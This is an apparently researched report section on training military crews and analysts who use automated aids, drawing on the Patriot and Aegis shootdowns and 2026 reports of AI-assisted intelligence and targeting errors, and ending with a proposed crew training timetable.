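Before the update, the operator achieved the best accuracy, 92%, by following the aid in clear scenes and overruling it in cluttered ones. After the update, the same rule gives 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 86%, which is worse than always following the aid or always ignoring it. Reversing the rule gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 90%. A notice that the new version is "88% accurate, as before" would be true, but an operator who kept the old rule would make 40 more errors per 1,000 images than one who reversed it.

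Operators would correct this slowly on their own. With the slow learning rate of 0.03 that Strickland and colleagues found in several groups, an operator who thought the aid was 60% accurate in clutter would need about 37 cluttered images to rate it above 80%. That is about 185 images in all, assuming the operator learns the right answer every time.

The argument for retraining after updates rests on this kind of reasoning rather than on experiments that compared retrained operators with others. *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction* (Strauch, 2017) offers indirect support from a review of transport accidents, which found operators making identical errors with automation across 30 years. One reason was that training programmes lacked the time and resources to teach automated systems fully, so operators had to learn them on the job. An update without training puts experienced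 operators in a similar position.

Repeating the whole course after every update would be expensive and usually unnecessary. Trainers can first compare the old and new versions on stored cases from each kind of situation. If operators should still rely on the aid in the same situations, a short notice with the new figures may be enough. If the update reverses the right choice in any situation, operators should practise on those cases with feedback before they start using the new version. That practice should also include situations where the old rule still holds, so that operators do not start to doubt the aid in every situation.

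## How should armed forces train crews who use automated aids?

Air defence crews may have seconds to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, often after hours without incident. An automated aid does much of the identifying, and mistaking one for the other can kill people. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are missile systems with similar automation, and crews of both have shot down aircraft that were no threat. The two services' lessons come mostly from investigations and expert judgement, which are better evidence of what went wrong than of which training would have prevented it.

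### Patriot and Aegis

Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and help identify them. In their most automatic modes, they fire at targets that meet set criteria unless someone intervenes. CSET argues that the two services nevertheless taught their crews opposite habits.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Several sailors identify each track, even if the system could do it |
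| Message in training | React quickly and trust the system | Equipment can fail, and the crew is responsible |
| Best-known error | Shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 |

The comparison suggests that rules and training can push crews towards misuse or disuse of much the same machine. There have been too few disasters to show which approach is safer. The evidence about Aegis includes a Navy manual that warned trainees about faulty equipment, but it dates from 1991, three years after the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it doesn't show how that crew had trained.

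Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

The 1991 manual also required sailors to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if they were short of time and got no correct reply to an electronic identification signal. This rule was risky because, as with the soldiers' transponders, the lack of a reply is good evidence of an enemy only where nearly all non-enemy aircraft would reply.

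### The 2003 shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, according to *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams for Air* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), a guide for the Army's air defence commanders. CSET counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The 11 engagements exclude every friendly aircraft that passed safely, so the share that were against allied aircraft (18%) is not the rate at which Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft.

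*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, gives the fullest account of the two shootdowns. In the first, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18.

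The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error by acting on a wrong classification. The F-18 case mainly involved confusion about modes, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Figures on how often Patriot classifies tracks correctly might have made the crew in the Tornado case more cautious, but would not have helped an officer who did not know, or had forgotten, that the order would launch a missile.

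### How the crews had trained

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information never reached operator training, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users. The Army taught crews to fight air battles through fixed drills, much as it taught them to set up the equipment, and tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Its own board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

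Crews could pass every drill and still be unprepared, because the drills rarely required them to doubt the system. Some people Hawley and Mares's team interviewed compared the entry-level crew certificate to a learner's permit.

### What the Army researchers urged

In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco recommend that crews learn manual operation before automated operation. Drawing on Lee and See, they add that training should cover how reliable the system is, why it fails and how the situation affects it. They also recommend regular simulator sessions.

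Hawley and Mares turn this into two stages. Crews first develop what the researchers call routine expertise by mastering ordinary air battles. They then develop adaptive expertise by practising on confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises, as the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had recommended. Instructors give immediate feedback and explain why each decision was right or wrong. Trainees start to recognise a scenario after about three uses, so a crew that runs one a week for 270 days needs at least 13 different scenarios.

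The researchers also wanted much longer training. They describe a Patriot battalion that required soldiers to qualify individually in basic skills within 90 days of arrival, in a crew within 180 days and at an advanced level within 270. By contrast, they cite a rule of thumb that entry-level expertise takes 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time practice. At that rate, 270 days is about 1,850 hours. Israeli Patriot officers trained for at least 31 months before full certification as tactical control officers, and US air traffic controllers trained for 28 to 40 months.

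These comparisons show what other organisations consider necessary, but they don't measure how many errors the extra months prevent. The 5,000-hour rule is a rough figure for complex skills in general. Experiments by Singh and colleagues on longer automation training suggest that more hours of the same drills might not help much.

The Army did make some changes. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had accepted Patriot could be wrong. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learned how to query the system's classifications. But courses had not become much longer, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. This resembles the Berlin experiments, in which people learned to doubt only the function that had failed. Crews who rehearse the Tornado and F-18 cases may learn to recognise those two problems and few others.

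### What combat adds

Crews often never find out whether they were right. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was confident that Patriot had worked against Iraqi Scud missiles, and Hawley thinks this confidence made it complacent. But scientists were already disputing Patriot's success that year. If they were right, the Army's trust was based partly on false feedback. Trainers should therefore use recorded battles only if investigators later established what each object was.

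Airports add fake threats to real luggage to make up for missing data on outcomes, but an air defence unit can't safely do the same with live systems. The F-18 shootdown began with a false missile track on a live system. Fake threats belong in a simulator or on a console that cannot fire.

Conditions also change, so an accuracy figure from one war may be wrong in the next. The Army built Patriot to fight aircraft, has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since 1991, and in 2007 expected it to face cruise missiles and drones as well. Enemies can change their tactics to confuse the system. Hawley and Mares warn that the surprises of 2003 were only examples of what could go wrong. Trainers should therefore say which targets, traffic and software version an accuracy figure describes.

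Crews rarely stay together long enough to build experience. Hawley blames routine personnel practices for moving Patriot operators on before they become truly proficient. Long deployments add strain. TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* quotes General James Mingus as saying that only 14 Patriot battalions were available and that one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. Crews on a deployment that long would need several refreshers before they came home.

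Operators in the Berlin simulation had time to open the data behind each diagnosis. A crew facing a ballistic missile may not have that time, so it has to do some of the checking in advance. For example, crew members could confirm before a shift which mode each launcher is in, which friendly aircraft to expect and when they will let the system fire by itself. Trainers can then test at full speed whether the crew sticks to those decisions.

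### Do high stakes prevent misuse?

Dzindolet and colleagues speculated in their work for the Army that people seldom over-rely on a machine when lives are at stake. If so, disuse is the greater danger in combat. The Tornado shootdown is evidence against their speculation, because the crew accepted a wrong warning in a life-or-death decision.

High stakes may instead push people towards whatever seems to protect them. A real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the Patriot unit's own radar, so fear and the machine's warning both pushed the crew towards firing. On the Vincennes, fear also pushed the crew towards firing, and they fired even though the machine's correct information didn't support it. This explanation fits both cases, but two cases can't establish it. A simulator study could test it by varying whether the suspected missile threatens the crew or someone else.

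Disuse is also a serious danger. Hawley notes that in a mass missile attack, operators who don't trust the automation enough could hold it back and be overwhelmed. Misuse by a few crews can also lead a whole force into disuse. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get that authorisation, but no more came during that campaign.

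Trainers therefore can't assume that combat will correct either problem. They need some scenarios in which the frightening interpretation is wrong and others in which it is right and hesitation is fatal.

### AI errors in the war with Iran

News reports from September 2026 describe two serious errors involving AI during the US war with Iran, but they establish little about what individual operators did.

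*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. According to Ynet's summary of CNN's findings, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the AI-assisted report was wrong and nearly triggered a US raid. These facts do not show whether an analyst accepted a false AI output without checking it, checked it and missed the error, or introduced the error while using the tool.

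In the other error, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline mentions only AI, but the article lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as contributing causes alongside overreliance on AI.

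"Overreliance" here could mean that a commander replaced analysts' work with software, or that an analyst failed to question a recommendation. Only the second would be automation bias by an operator. Feedback on the software's past accuracy might not have revealed that the images were old, but training could teach analysts to check the date of the evidence behind every target.

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, though the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. A second AI tool will not catch an error like the one at Minab if it relies on the same outdated image as the first.

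The pace of the strikes may also have left people little time to check. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every minute and a half, with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled command and intelligence system. This rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and may have prepared targets in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. If they are right, training will not be enough unless commanders also give analysts time to apply it.

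### What the rules require

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The 2012 version required the armed services to train commanders and operators to understand a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do. The services also had to certify that operators had been trained. The 2012 version did not set a minimum number of training hours or require crews to show that they could catch the system's errors.

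Certification without such a test may mean little. Hawley describes an older requirement for "positive human control" of automated air defences. Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and officials said they met it even when they did little more than seat someone at the console.

The directive also concerns weapon systems, but software that drafts an intelligence report, as in the case of the Chinese ship, can start a military operation without being part of a weapon. Armed forces need training standards for the analysts who use it too. Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

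### A little knowledge of AI

A short general course on AI may not fill this gap. CSET cites research suggesting that people who know nothing about a technology may reject it, while those who know a little may become overconfident in it. Some of this research comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), and Kahn also co-wrote the CSET study.

In one experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries used a decision aid to identify aircraft in a national-security task. People with the least AI background were slightly more inclined to reject the aid's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most.

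The researchers measured what participants already knew and did not assign anyone to a course, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public rather than trained crews. Still, the result is a reason not to treat completing an introductory AI course as proof that someone is ready.

### A sample timetable for an air defence crew

The timetable below is an inference from the evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Its 90-, 180- and 270-day deadlines come from the battalion that Hawley and Mares describe.

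| When | What the crew does | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Identifies recorded tracks without the aid and rates its confidence | Expert advice from Hawley and colleagues; provides a baseline for later comparison |
| By day 90 | Practises with the aid and sees both accuracy scores for each kind of track | Beck and colleagues found less disuse after feedback; Wang's team found more appropriate reliance when people knew the aid's reliability |
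| Days 90–180 | Fights ordinary air battles, with seeded failures in detection, classification and recommendation | The Berlin experiments by Bahner, Manzey and colleagues |
| Days 180–270 | Faces unbriefed surprises at full speed, including mode changes and false tracks | The 2003 shootdowns; expert advice from Hawley and Mares |
| After day 270 | Stays together where possible and keeps training under an experienced crew | Israeli and air traffic control practice; no direct test |
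| Six weeks before deployment | Takes an unannounced test, then practises with the expected mix of aircraft, threats and rules | Bryant's work on combat identification, and calculations showing how the mix changes what a warning means |
| During deployment | Has a refresher after one month and then at least every six months, with short manual sessions on a simulator | Research on spacing and skill decay; Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment on manual periods |
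| After a software update or new threat | Practises the cases in which the right choice has changed | Reasoning from changes in accuracy; no direct test |

If a soldier has seen both accuracy scores and still refuses an aid that is clearly better, the instructor should ask why. Beck and colleagues added scenario training to feedback, and similar training may help a soldier who simply prefers to decide alone.

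Seeded failures should not make up most of the practice. Every test also needs some friendly aircraft that the system identifies correctly, and enough real threats to show whether the crew still fires when it should.

A short test can't certify a crew precisely. If a crew catches nine of ten seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Trainers can combine results from many crews to judge the course, and keep testing each crew with new scenarios for as long as it works together. If a deployment cuts the schedule short, they should keep the mode changes, the seeded failures and the practice with local traffic, and drop repeats of drills the crew can already do.
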